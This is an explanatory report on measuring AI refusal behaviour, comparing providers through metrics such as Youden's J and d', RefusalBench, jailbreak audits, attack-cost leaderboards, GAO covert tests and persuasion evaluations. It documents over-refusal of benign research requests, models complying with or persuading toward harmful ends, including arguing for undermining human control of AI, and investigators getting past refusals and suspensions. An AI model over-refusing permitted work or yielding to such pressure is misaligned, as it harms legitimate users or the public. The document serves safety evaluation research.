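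Suppose systems A and B each refuse 190 of 200 harmful requests, but A refuses 10 of 200 harmless requests and B refuses 80. Both refuse 95% of harmful requests, so A's J is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 and B's is 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55.

J depends on how difficult both lists are. If the harmless requests are so plainly innocent that every system answers them, J equals the refusal rate on harmful requests. This is a growing problem with older lists. When Jordan used the classic over-refusal sets, systems already answered nearly all the requests in them.

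### Ability to discriminate and readiness to refuse

B might have a lower J than A because it is worse at recognising harmful requests or because it refuses more readily when it is unsure. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, separates these two explanations. It assumes that the system gives each request an internal score for how harmful it seems, that the scores of harmful and harmless requests form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, and that the system refuses any request that scores above a threshold.

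The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, is called d' ("d-prime"). It measures how well the system's refusals separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves, and a lower c means that the system refuses more readily. If H and F are the refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests, and z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve:

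d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

| | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | J | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 95% | 5% | 0.90 | 3.29 | 0 |
| System B | 95% | 40% | 0.55 | 1.90 | −0.70 |
| A with B's criterion | 99% | 17% | 0.82 | 3.29 | −0.70 |

B is worse than A at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and it also refuses more readily. The last row shows A adjusted to refuse as readily as B, with its ability to tell the two kinds of request apart unchanged. It would refuse more harmful requests, but its J would fall. J therefore depends on both properties, while d' measures only the ability to tell the requests apart, as long as the bell curves are a reasonable approximation.

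A system prompt can change the criterion without changing d' much. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models the same requests under eight kinds of system prompt. All 13 refused more readily when the prompt prioritised refusing unsafe requests (average criterion 0.30) than when it prioritised answering (0.55). For a model with a d' of 2.4, that difference would raise refusals of harmful requests from about 74% to 82% and refusals of harmless ones from 4% to 7%. A provider could therefore improve its headline refusal rate by rewriting a system prompt, without making its model better at recognising harm.

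Gupta and Tanwisuth's scores for individual models are less useful for comparing providers. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a d' of 4.1, GPT-6 Astra 3.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 2.9, but each of these models received only 28 to 30 requests, compared with 850 for the ten open-weight models. The number of requests also limits how high d' can go. A rate of 0% or 100% has no finite z, so researchers usually add half a refusal to the count and one request to the total. With that correction, a model that makes no mistakes has a d' of about 3.6 on 8 harmful and 20 harmless requests, and about 6.0 on 600 harmful and 250 harmless ones.

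### A blank image can move the threshold

Attaching an irrelevant image can change how readily a model refuses. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) added a blank white image to 1,319 harmless and 655 harmful requests, none of which mentioned an image. They tested 17 open-weight models, five of them both with and without reasoning, which gave 22 settings. The image clearly moved the refusal threshold in 17 settings, making the model stricter in 10 and looser in 7. In 14 settings, the refusal rates for harmless and harmful requests both changed clearly, and in each of these settings they rose or fell together.

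The table shows three of the models, with text only and then with the image.

| Model | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | J | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 77% → 93% | 5% → 16% | 0.72 → 0.77 | 2.42 → 2.44 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (Clean) | 62% → 29% | 21% → 5% | 0.41 → 0.25 | 1.11 → 1.12 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 90% → 97% | 40% → 74% | 0.50 → 0.23 | 1.53 → 1.19 |

Gemma and LLaVA distinguished harmful from harmless requests about as well with the image as without it, though Gemma's J rose and LLaVA's fell. A tester who sent only harmful requests would conclude that the image made Qwen3-VL-2B safer, and would miss that with the image the model also refused three-quarters of the harmless requests.

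Ordinary photographs mostly had the same effect as the blank image, while neutral text of the same length mostly did not. Zhang and colleagues did not check whether the answers to harmful requests contained anything harmful, so the drop in LLaVA's refusals may overstate the danger. They also did not test any hosted products. Still, a system's refusal rate on a text-only test may not match how often it refuses requests that include pictures.

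### RefusalBench

*RefusalBench* used J to compare 19 models from 13 providers in May 2026. Its 141 prompts ask for help with computational protein design and are grouped into 47 matched triples. The three prompts in a triple set the same task for different proteins. The benign version names a human protein. The borderline version names one from a dangerous or high-priority germ, such as the bacterium that causes tuberculosis. The dual-use version names a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled organisms. ("Dual-use" research can serve both good and harmful ends.) All three are written as ordinary research requests.

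Each model replied to each prompt five times under the same short system prompt. Three judge models labelled each reply on a five-level scale, and the researchers used the majority label. As a positive control, the researchers wrote 15 prompts that ask for something harmful with no medical or defensive purpose, which any well-trained model should refuse. Each model also replied to each of these prompts five times, and the researchers used a list of phrases to detect refusals.

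The researchers define strict refusal in more than one way. In the methods section, they count direct refusals and replies with no usable content, but in the main results they count direct and indirect refusals, where an indirect refusal deflects the request or answers a narrower one. The figures below use the main results definition. Overall refusal rates ran from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6, although another passage gives the extremes as 0.6% and 94.9%. The choice of definition affects some models more than others. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 17% of dual-use prompts by the main results definition and 9% by the methods section definition.

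The table lists the 13 models that refused most often. The harmful prompts are the dual-use prompts for the first J and the 15 control prompts for the second. For both, the harmless prompts are the benign ones.

| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | Overall | J (dual-use) | Control | J (control) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91% | 97% | 95% | 95% | 0.04 | 100% | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77% | 96% | 100% | 91% | 0.23 | 100% | 0.23 |
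| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33% | 91% | 100% | 75% | 0.67 | 100% | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33% | 92% | 100% | 75% | 0.67 | 100% | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32% | 91% | 100% | 75% | 0.68 | 100% | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 52% | 88% | 66% | 0.30 | 100% | 0.42 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3% | 54% | 82% | 46% | 0.79 | 100% | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4% | 16% | 42% | 21% | 0.38 | 11% | 0.06 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6% | 6% | 14% | 9% | 0.08 | 72% | 0.66 |
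| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4% | 3% | 17% | 8% | 0.13 | 96% | 0.92 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 3% | 3% | 9% | 5% | 0.06 | 48% | 0.45 |
| GLM-5 | 0% | 0% | 9% | 3% | 0.09 | 73% | 0.73 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 0% | 1% | 7% | 3% | 0.06 | 89% | 0.89 |

The other six models, from Google, DeepSeek, Amazon, Mistral and Meta, refused at most about 1% of prompts and had a J of 0.03 or less on dual-use prompts. Three of them (DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 70B) refused only one of 75 control requests.

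Kimi K2.6 refused most often but ranks thirteenth by J on dual-use prompts, because it refused benign prompts nearly as often as dual-use ones. Grok 4.20 ranks seventh by refusals and first by J. Claude Opus 4.7 refused more of all prompts than Opus 4.6 (91% compared with 75%) but had a lower J (0.23 compared with 0.67), because 21 of the 23 prompts it newly refused were benign. Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt, so this list could not have shown any improvement on harmful requests.

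Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks eighth when J is calculated with the dual-use prompts as the harmful set, and second with the control prompts. The public *RefusalBench* leaderboard uses the control prompts, so its order differs from that of the paper's main analysis. The leaderboard also includes Claude Opus 4.8, which refused 57% of benign prompts. Opus 4.7 refused more, but two of the three judges had changed by the time Opus 4.8 was tested.

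J also does not measure how much help a model gives when it does not refuse. Grok and Gemini 3.1 Pro each gave full help with 16% of dual-use prompts. Grok refused nearly all the rest, while Gemini gave partial, hedged help with 64% and so has a far lower J. The researchers did not assess the content of that partial help, so it is unknown whether it was dangerous. If it was mostly harmless, J greatly understates Gemini's safety, as a refusal rate would for any model trained to give safe completions.

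Grok's first place also depends on using J rather than d'. With the usual correction, the published rates give Claude Opus 4.6 a d' of about 3.3 and Grok about 2.8. Opus 4.6's figure depends heavily on how the correction handles a perfect score. If the sample size is taken as 47 prompts instead of 235 replies, d' is about 2.7 for Opus 4.6 and 2.6 for Grok.

### How precise these scores are

Seven models refused the control prompts in all 75 of their replies. *RefusalBench* gives each model a 95% confidence interval of 95.1% to 100%, which is correct if the replies are independent. But the 75 replies are five to each of 15 prompts, and these models treated every repeat of a prompt alike. Treating each prompt as one observation reduces the lower limit of the Wilson interval to 79.6%. Even that may be too high, because the prompts come from only eight templates. Treating each template as one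 observation gives 67.6%. The researchers expect a well-aligned model to refuse at least 95% of such prompts, but this test is too small to show that a model would do so on a wider set.

The top places by J are uncertain for the same reason. Grok leads Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 0.11. Treating all replies as independent gives a margin of error of about 0.08, which is smaller than the lead. But if the 47 prompts in each tier are treated as the independent units, the margin is about 0.18, and either model could be ahead. Both margins are rough because they ignore that the two models received the same prompts.

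### Why Anthropic's models refused so often

After allowing for the type of task and the level of risk, the researchers also estimated that the odds of refusal were 21.03 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others. (Odds are refusals divided by non-refusals, so a 50% refusal rate means odds of 1 and a 95% rate means odds of 19.) Anthropic's four models refused 44% of benign prompts, 93% of borderline ones and all the dual-use ones. The other providers' models averaged 13%, 17% and 25%.

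The 95% interval for the odds ratio is 14.58 to 30.34 allowing for correlation between replies to the same prompt, and 5.70 to 77.55 allowing instead for correlation between replies from the same model. The wider interval suits a claim about providers better, because the analysis included thousands of replies but only 18 models, four of them from Anthropic. More prompts would add little evidence about how a fifth Anthropic model would behave. Three of the four Anthropic models are also successive versions of Opus, so even the wider interval may be too narrow. Both intervals exclude 1, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, although Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 refused more often than any Claude model.

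The researchers attribute the difference to Anthropic's "access path" (everything between the user and the reply, including any filters) rather than to the models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training). One of their reasons is that 99.8% of Anthropic's refusals had the same label, "safety policy". This is weak evidence, because the benchmark automatically gave that label to replies that a provider's filter had blocked. The blocks themselves are much better evidence, because every refusal from an Anthropic model on the control prompts came back as filtered content.

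A smaller experiment with 36 of the prompts and four other system prompts supports the same conclusion. Claude Opus 4.7's overall refusal rate varied by only 5.6 points across the four, and Sonnet 4.6's by 6.7, whereas Amazon Nova Pro's rose from zero to 87% when it was instructed to decline anything doubtful. The Claude rates varied little partly because both models refused every borderline and dual-use prompt throughout, so only their responses to benign prompts changed the overall rate. Sonnet refused 42% of benign prompts with no system prompt and 62% when the user was described as a credentialed researcher, although that description was presumably meant to reduce refusals. Some part of the access path evidently responds to context, but the experiment does not show whether it is the filter or the model.

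### Which refusals count as mistakes

J is only meaningful if the requests have been sorted correctly. The main analysis in *RefusalBench* uses legitimate research requests about dangerous organisms in place of harmful ones, so a model gets credit for refusing a scientist who wants to neutralise a toxin. Some biologists would call that an over-refusal, while a biosecurity specialist might want models to refuse some of the borderline prompts too. The control prompts avoid this dispute, but there are only 15, and the researchers keep the wording private, so outsiders cannot check whether they agree with how they were sorted.

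The same problem arises outside biology. Pattison and colleagues tested 18 model configurations on requests for help getting round rules that were unjust, absurd, unfairly applied or imposed without authority, or that had a justified exception. In one case, a journalist wanted to evade an authoritarian government's censors. The models refused 75.4% of all the requests. Pattison and colleagues count these refusals as moral failures, but a test that labels all rule-breaking as harmful would count them as successes. Relabelling the same replies in this way could reverse the ranking of two providers.

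Even people who agree on the labels may disagree about how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose a share P of all requests is harmful, and failing to refuse one is w times as bad as refusing a harmless one. The average cost per request is then:

P × w × (1 − H) + (1 − P) × F

Ranking systems by this cost is certain to give the same order as ranking them by J only if w = (1 − P)/P. Smits (2010) derived this relationship for medical tests in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*. Smits showed that J treats the two errors as equally undesirable only when half of the people tested have the disease, although Youden had described the index as treating them equally. Ranking by J treats one missed refusal as being as bad as three over-refusals if a quarter of requests are harmful, and as bad as 999 if one request in 1,000 is harmful.

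A reader can instead work out what value of w would change the ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 18 points more of the dual-use prompts than Grok and 29 points more of the benign ones. With equal numbers of each, as in the benchmark, Sonnet ranks above Grok if the reader considers a missed refusal more than 1.6 times as bad as an over-refusal. For Claude Opus 4.7, the threshold is about 4 times. If only one request in 1,000 were harmful, Sonnet's threshold would rise to about 1,600 times. Many people would accept 1,600 needless refusals to stop someone from building a biological weapon, but fewer would accept them to block one of these dual-use prompts, since most people who send such prompts are probably doing research.

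## What recent comparisons of providers found

In 2026, testers found gaps between providers that ranged from a few percentage points on some tests to about 90 on others. They tested different models under different kinds of pressure and counted different things as failures. Some rankings hold up after allowing for sampling error, though often only at the top and bottom.

### Four chatbots under persistent pressure

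Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), in *Online Harms AI Audit*, asked whether popular chatbots would produce the kinds of content covered by a Canadian bill, the Safe Social Media Act. In May and June 2026, the three McGill University researchers tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude through both the API and the public website, and Meta AI through its website only, making seven systems in all.

The audit used ten harmful goals in six categories: intimate images made without consent, bullying of children, self-harm by children, hatred, violence and terrorism. An open-weight Qwen model played the user. It pursued each goal three times in English and three times in French with every system, starting from a harmless topic and escalating over as many as 20 turns. A larger Qwen model judged each reply, so no provider's model judged its own replies. A run succeeded if any reply was specific and convincing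 enough to count as full compliance.

Each system therefore had 60 runs. Of all 420 runs, 145 (35%) succeeded. The table gives the number of successes for each system, with 95% Wilson intervals calculated in two ways. The first treats all 60 runs as independent, and the second treats only the ten goals as independent, because six runs share each goal.

| System | Successful runs | Interval, 60 runs | Interval, 10 goals |
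|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, API | 1 (2%) | 0–9% | 0–30% |
| Meta AI, website | 3 (5%) | 2–14% | 1–34% |
| Claude, website | 4 (7%) | 3–16% | 1–37% |
| ChatGPT, website | 23 (38%) | 27–51% | 16–67% |
| ChatGPT, API | 37 (62%) | 49–73% | 33–84% |
| Gemini, API | 37 (62%) | 49–73% | 33–84% |
| Gemini, website | 40 (67%) | 54–77% | 37–87% |

The best interval for each system is probably between the narrower and the wider one. Gemini's three runs at the same goal in the same language had mixed outcomes half the time, so repeating a run did add information. Even with the wider intervals, Claude's API does better than the APIs of ChatGPT and Gemini. But a repeat of the audit could easily change the order of the three safest systems and the order of the three least safe.

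These results also apply only to particular models. The Claude tests used Haiku 4.5, a small model, on both the API and the website. ChatGPT's website mostly used GPT-5.3-mini and occasionally GPT-5.5, while the API test used GPT-5.3-chat. Steel and colleagues therefore cannot tell whether the ChatGPT website's lower rate came from extra safeguards or from the different models.

Meta AI's low rate of 5% came largely from a filter that blocked 87% of its runs. The filter often stopped the conversation at the harmless opening message and locked the account for 24 hours. The audit did not measure over-refusal, so the rate could be low partly because the system refuses too much.

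Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash during the audit, so the researchers compared it with its predecessor through the API. Attacks succeeded in 35 of 60 runs against the older model (58%) and 37 of 60 against the newer one (62%). Even if all the runs were independent, the 95% interval for the change would run from about −14 to +21 points. The audit could therefore have missed a sizable improvement or decline in resistance to attacks.

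Some individual categories also changed greatly, which the totals don't show. Successes fell from 10 of 12 to 4 of 12 for self-harm, but rose from 1 of 6 to 6 of 6 for bullying. Steel and colleagues argue that audits need to be repeated because of such changes. However, neither change is statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction for six categories, and all the bullying runs had the same goal.

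The newer Gemini model also yielded more often in English (77%) than in French (47%). Steel and colleagues consider this gap too large to be noise, but with seven systems to compare, chance alone would produce at least one gap this significant about a fifth of the time.

Using more goals would have settled many of these questions at little cost, since the API fees for the whole audit came to about $42. Website tests are harder to expand because providers limit account creation.

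Models may also rank differently under persistent pressure than on single requests. Cisco's *proprietary problems* tested 15 proprietary models with 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total, and the two kinds of test ranked the models differently. If Cisco divided the multi-turn attacks equally, each model received about 466. At a 50% success rate, and if the attacks were independent, the margin of error would be about 4.5 points, so chance could explain some swaps between neighbouring models but not large changes in rank.

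### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Artificial Analysis launched its Safety Index on 1 December 2026 with 56 models, far more than the Canadian audit covers. The index measures whether models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones about the same kind of harm. Its score combines five evaluations. Four are Artificial Analysis's versions of the public tests FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench. The company wrote the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to test whether refusals hold under common methods of overriding them.

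The original *FORTRESS* (2025) has 500 expert-written adversarial prompts about weapons of mass destruction and explosives, political violence and terrorism, and other crime. Each prompt comes with a harmless counterpart and its own four to seven yes-or-no questions for judging the reply. The questions let a judge check for specific dangerous content instead of deciding whether the reply seems harmful in general.

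By the formula for separate lists, 500 independent prompts are enough to distinguish a failure rate of 10% from one of 5%, but distinguishing 5% from 3% takes about 1,500. A test with 500 prompts can identify weak systems but may not reliably rank the best ones.

The overall score is a weighted mean of two rates: how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones. Artificial Analysis gives the first rate more weight because the harms are severe, and this choice can change how models rank. For example, if system G refuses 98% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones, while system H refuses 92% and answers 97%, G ranks first only if the first rate gets more than about 74% of the weight. A reader who cares more about over-refusal would do better to look at the two rates separately.

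Artificial Analysis limited the first version to harms that almost everyone condemns, such as help with biological weapons, and left out subjects on which people disagree about the right response, such as bias and manipulation. This avoids many of the labelling disputes that affect *RefusalBench*, but it also means that readers can learn little from a high score about how a model handles borderline requests.

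Proprietary models run with any filters that their makers apply to the API, while open-weight models run without such filters, so a proprietary model may rank higher because of better training, a better filter or both. Artificial Analysis also checks whether the API or the model refused, which can help separate these explanations.

A provider's safeguards can change which model answers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when Artificial Analysis ran Claude Fable 5 on its Intelligence Index, a set of tests of useful work, the system fell back to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, on about 8% of tasks. Artificial Analysis included those answers in Fable's score. Vals AI, another testing company, published one set of scores with the fallback answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure.

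Safety tests have the same problem. If Fable declines a harmful request and Opus then answers it, the user still gets help, so testers measuring the product's safety should count the final answer. A tester measuring Fable itself would need to report the fallbacks separately.

### The chance of a break and its price

Gray Swan publishes the chance that a single attempt gets a model to help with chemical or biological weapons. The company has tested 54 models with single-turn and multi-turn attacks. The table shows its results for three models released in November 2026.

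| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

About 290 independent attempts per model would distinguish Astra's chemical rate from Gemini's, but distinguishing the biological rates of the two OpenAI models would take about 29,500. It is therefore much easier to establish that OpenAI leads Google than to establish which of its own two models ranks higher.

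Gray Swan takes its attacks from public contests in which people try to break anonymous models. Between 16 and 27 November 2026, 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and broke them 157,308 times, or 2.8 times per 100 messages. Of the 24 models Gray Swan ranked, GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break, at 0.3%, and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest, at 11.4%.

The precision of these rates depends much more on the number of people and methods than on the number of messages. Only 1,179 people achieved any breaks, an average of 133 each, and someone who finds a method that works will probably use it again. The margin of error for the overall rate is therefore probably larger than the 0.01 points or so it would be if every message were independent. The large gap between the hardest and easiest models probably reflects a real difference, but small gaps in the middle may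 not.

Using attacks from earlier contests could also favour some providers, because an attack developed against one company's models may work better on that company's next model than on a competitor's. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which makes it harder for companies to train against them but does not remove this possible bias.

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from each of four models, instead of measuring how often attacks succeeded. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack that FAR.AI tried, and it found no method that worked reliably across requests for less than an estimated $14,000. FAR.AI reported that attacks on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each worked for under $300.

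A price accounts for repeated attempts, while a rate per attempt does not. A 1% chance of success per attempt offers little protection if attempts cost a few cents each, but a good deal if each takes an expert a day. Prices also depend on the testers' skill, and another team might find a cheaper method. The $14,000 is a lower limit for the attacks that FAR.AI tried, so it can't show whether Fable or Sol is safer. Those two models differ much more clearly from the other two, since the prices for the two pairs differ by a factor of more than 45.

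### Persuasion on extreme topics

FAR.AI's researchers found an even larger gap when they asked models to persuade someone else to do harm. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) used the Attempt-to-Persuade Eval, which measures how often a model tries to persuade a user of a given claim, on topics ranging from desserts to terrorism. The researchers developed the test in 2025 after noticing that models that refused to help with a crime would often agree to persuade someone to commit it.

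The 2026 update tested three newer models. On topics that are uncontroversially harmful, such as mass murder and child sexual abuse, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted persuasion less than 10% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro did so almost every time and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 35% of the time. The researchers did not use any special method to override refusals, so these rates measure compliance with plain requests.

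Kowal and colleagues give percentages without the number of prompts, so a reader cannot calculate confidence intervals. But even 20 independent prompts would distinguish Gemini 3 Pro from GPT-5.1 and Claude. Two attempts in 20 would give an interval of 3% to 30%, and 19 in 20 would give 76% to 99%. The order of GPT-5.1 and Claude is much less certain.

Gemini's rate depended heavily on how much it was set to reason before replying. It attempted persuasion about 90% of the time when set to reason only a little, and about 25% when set to reason at length. GPT-5.1 and Claude stayed near zero at either setting. A tester could therefore find a gap of about 90 or about 25 percentage points between Google and the other companies, depending on the setting used.

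The wording of the instructions mattered less. Gemini still complied 75% of the time when the researchers removed two sentences that described the task as research and urged the model to be persuasive. Google's models varied widely in this test. Compliance had risen and fallen sharply across successive versions of Gemini Pro over the previous year, with no steady trend towards refusal. The smaller Gemini 3 Flash attempted persuasion less often than Gemini 3 Pro, the reverse of the previous generation.

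Claude's result seems to conflict with Nogueira and colleagues' experiment, where Claude Opus 4.7 wrote persuasive essays in about half of conversations. Most of those essays were about creationism, the flat earth or climate change, and they usually came after several turns of pressure. Kowal and colleagues also found far more compliance on disputed subjects, with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refusing only 15–20% of requests to argue for conspiracy theories or for undermining human control of AI. A provider's model can rank first at refusing requests to promote terrorism and still write one-sided essays about false beliefs.

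Anthropic's models did better than Google's in the Canadian audit and in both of FAR.AI's comparisons. OpenAI's models did about as well as Anthropic's in the FAR.AI tests, but OpenAI's API had the same success rate as Google's in the audit. This difference could come from the models, because the audit used GPT-5.3-chat while FAR.AI tested GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, or from the type of request or the pressure.

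### The US government's covert tests

In spring 2026, GAO investigators secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, which GAO had identified as the four most used platforms. They gave two platforms a scenario involving explosives and the other two a scenario involving the electrical grid. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) reports that GAO assigned the platforms to scenarios at random.

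The requests triggered safeguards on every platform, including refusals, deleted information and account suspensions. In each case the investigators got past them and obtained a plan in less than 12 hours. GAO used its own research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check that the plans were feasible. The platforms put together existing information within hours, which GAO says would otherwise have taken weeks or months.

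This is strong evidence that determined users could get dangerous help from all four platforms. The investigators checked whether the complete plan was feasible instead of judging isolated replies. Most refusal tests don't check feasibility.

The tests give no rate, however. GAO reports one successful outcome for each platform. If each came from a single campaign, the exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate of similar campaigns would run from 2.5% to 100%. A platform on which every campaign succeeds and one on which 1 in 20 succeeds could both produce this result.

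The tests also do not rank the platforms. All four had the same outcome, and GAO labels them A to D without naming them. Each platform faced only one scenario, so a difference in speed or detail could have come from the scenario rather than the platform. To produce a ranking, investigators of similar skill would have to run many campaigns on every platform, using both scenarios. They would also need a rule for when to stop, since an investigator who keeps going long enough may succeed against any of them.

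### American and Chinese models

Safety results do not divide neatly by country. On 3 December 2026, the testing company Arena published a ranking of 15 open-weight models, including American and Chinese ones. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), Arena selected 735 harmful requests about cyberattacks, fraud and invasion of privacy from 180,000 real conversations. Each model was given every request five times as an agent, with software tools but no internet connection, and other models judged whether it had actually helped.

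Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, had the lowest compliance rate, at 3.6% of runs. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had the second-lowest rate, at 8.4%, and M3.1 Flash, from the Chinese company MiniMax, had the highest, at 44.2%. Even if the four extra runs of each request added no information, the 95% intervals would be about 2.5–5.2%, 6.6–10.6% and 41–48%. These intervals do not overlap, so the order of the three models is clear for requests of this kind.

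On average, the 15 models complied with 15% of requests in a single run and with 28.8% at least once in five runs. For M3.1 Flash, the rate rose from 44.2% to 68.3%. If that model were equally likely to comply with every request, five independent runs would have raised its rate to about 95%. The smaller increase suggests that it refuses some requests consistently and complies with others almost every time.

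The ranking also shows why tests of agents need a different scoring rule. 凤凰网 reports that in 29.5% of cases, the model took some action before finally refusing. A judge that reads only the last message would count these cases as refusals, even if the action had caused harm. Runs that began with a tool call ended in compliance 26.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% for runs that began with text. This doesn't prove that replying in text first makes a model safer, because a model that is going to comply has more reason to start using tools.

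Arena describes the ranking as a preview and plans to test proprietary models next. The test requests come from real users, which addresses Kaur's criticism that standard test prompts bear little resemblance to actual requests. But no one argued with the models after they refused, so the results measure how consistently models respond to repeated requests, not whether they keep refusing when a user argues.

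An earlier study, *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026), compared proprietary and open models from the United States and China, including Grok 4.1 Fast and two image generators. It concludes that safety depends on the language, the type of input and the method of evaluation. Its project page, XSafeAI's *A Safety Report*, gives OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a safe rate of 97.24% in adversarial tests with images and text. On one of the benchmarks, an American model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and a Chinese one, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, both fell to about 60%. The 97% and 60% figures may cover different sets of prompts, so the gap between them is only approximate.

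The original FORTRESS results from 2025 show a similar pattern. On a scale from 0 to 100, where higher is worse, China's DeepSeek-R1 had an average risk score of 78, Gemini 2.5 Pro had 66 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 14. The two American models, Gemini and Claude, were 52 points apart, while Gemini and DeepSeek were only 12 points apart. Claude's low risk score came with a fairly high over-refusal score of 22.

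Chinese providers differ from one another just as much. In *RefusalBench*, Kimi K2.6 refused more prompts than any other model, while DeepSeek's model refused almost none. Averaging models by country would hide these differences, and the average would depend on which companies a tester included.

### Why companies' own figures do not fit in one table

AI companies publish refusal figures for their own models, but each uses its own prompts, policies and judges. Anthropic's 98.76% for Claude Opus 4.1, for example, cannot be compared directly with OpenAI's results for GPT-5.

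Published safety rates could even rank two companies' models in reverse order. Suppose companies X and Y each publish a safety rate for their own model on their own prompts, and someone later tests both models on both sets of prompts. The figures in this example are invented.

| | X's prompts | Y's prompts |
|---|---|---|
| X's model | 99% | 95% |
| Y's model | 99.5% | 97% |

Y's model does better than X's on both companies' lists of prompts. X's model appears safer only because each company published just its model's score on its own list, 99% for X and 97% for Y, and Y wrote harder prompts. A company that builds its list from requests its last model got wrong would be at the same disadvantage, although this is a sensible way to find problems.

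Other differences in method can have the same effect. Companies may differ in whether they count a safe overview as a success or require a refusal, whether they test the model alone or with its filters, and whether they report the share of replies or of prompts. Kaur found that companies also rarely give the exact numbers of failures and trials. Without these, readers usually cannot calculate an uncertainty interval for the rates, let alone correct for the differences in method.

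Google's evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro shows how a company's conclusion can depend on the size of its test. According to Kowal and colleagues, Google reported that the model attempted manipulation more often than earlier ones, but that it saw no evidence that the model was more successful at changing people's beliefs. The average odds of changing someone's beliefs had roughly doubled since Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the error bars were so wide that the increase was not statistically significant. The test was too small to establish an increase or rule out a large one, so a table that recorded the result as "no change" would be misleading.

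Companies can fill in the missing figures by testing each other's models. Anthropic and OpenAI did this in 2025, each running its own safety tests on the other's systems. A cross-test gives both companies' models the same prompts and uses the same judge, which removes the main obstacle to comparison. The tester still chooses prompts that reflect its own policies, and may already have trained its models to do well on them. A model's lead is therefore more credible if it appears on the competitor's tests than if it appears only on its own developer's tests.

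## What a difference in rates says about safety training

Suppose one provider's system refuses 95% of a list of harmful requests and another's refuses 75%, and the gap is too large for sampling error or judge mistakes to explain. The first provider may do better safety training, the part of training that teaches a model which requests to decline, but several other things can produce the same gap.

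### Other explanations for a gap

| Possible cause | Observation that would separate it from training |
|---|---|
| Provider filter | The gap closes when both models run without filters |
| System prompt | The gap closes when both models get the same system prompt |
| App or API | One version of a model refuses at different rates through different products |
| Policy on what to refuse | The gap closes on requests that both providers forbid |
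| Inability to do the task | The system also fails at harmless tasks of the same kind |
| Familiarity with the test | The gap closes on new prompts of the same kind |
| Recognising a test | The gap closes when the same requests look like ordinary use |

Training is the best explanation if the gap survives all these checks, and better still if it appears at a particular stage of training.

Two of the causes overlap with training. A provider with a more permissive policy will train its models to be more permissive, so the gap comes from training, but it shows that the companies had different aims, not that one failed to achieve its aim. A model trained on a public prompt list may also have learned to refuse those requests without learning to refuse similar ones.

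A strict filter can also hide a permissive model, and a cautious model can look permissive if the tester leaves out the requests that a filter blocked.

### Requests that a filter stops

The API often returns a code when a provider's filter blocks a request, so a tester can count blocks separately from refusals that the model writes. Jordan did this in August 2026 while looking for requests to use in the experiment on retreating to a smaller request. Each of six models received 7,664 prompts once. The prompts came from ten public test sets, and 601 were harmful, 1,149 controversial and 5,914 harmless.

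Claude Opus 5 wrote 790 refusals, and an input filter blocked another 794 prompts. Jordan concludes that half of the prompts the system refused never reached the model. This may be slightly too strong, because the paper also describes the blocks as happening "before or during generation", so the model may have started replying to some of those prompts.

The table shows how much the blocks matter on the three harmful sets. It includes GPT-5 mini for comparison because no input filter blocked any of its prompts.

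| Harmful prompts | Opus 5: blocked | Opus 5: refused by the model | Opus 5: total | GPT-5 mini: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench (97) | 18.6% | 71.1% | 89.7% | 91.8% |
| StrongREJECT (313) | 16.3% | 80.8% | 97.1% | 97.4% |
| HarmBench (191) | 34.6% | 59.7% | 94.2% | 94.2% |

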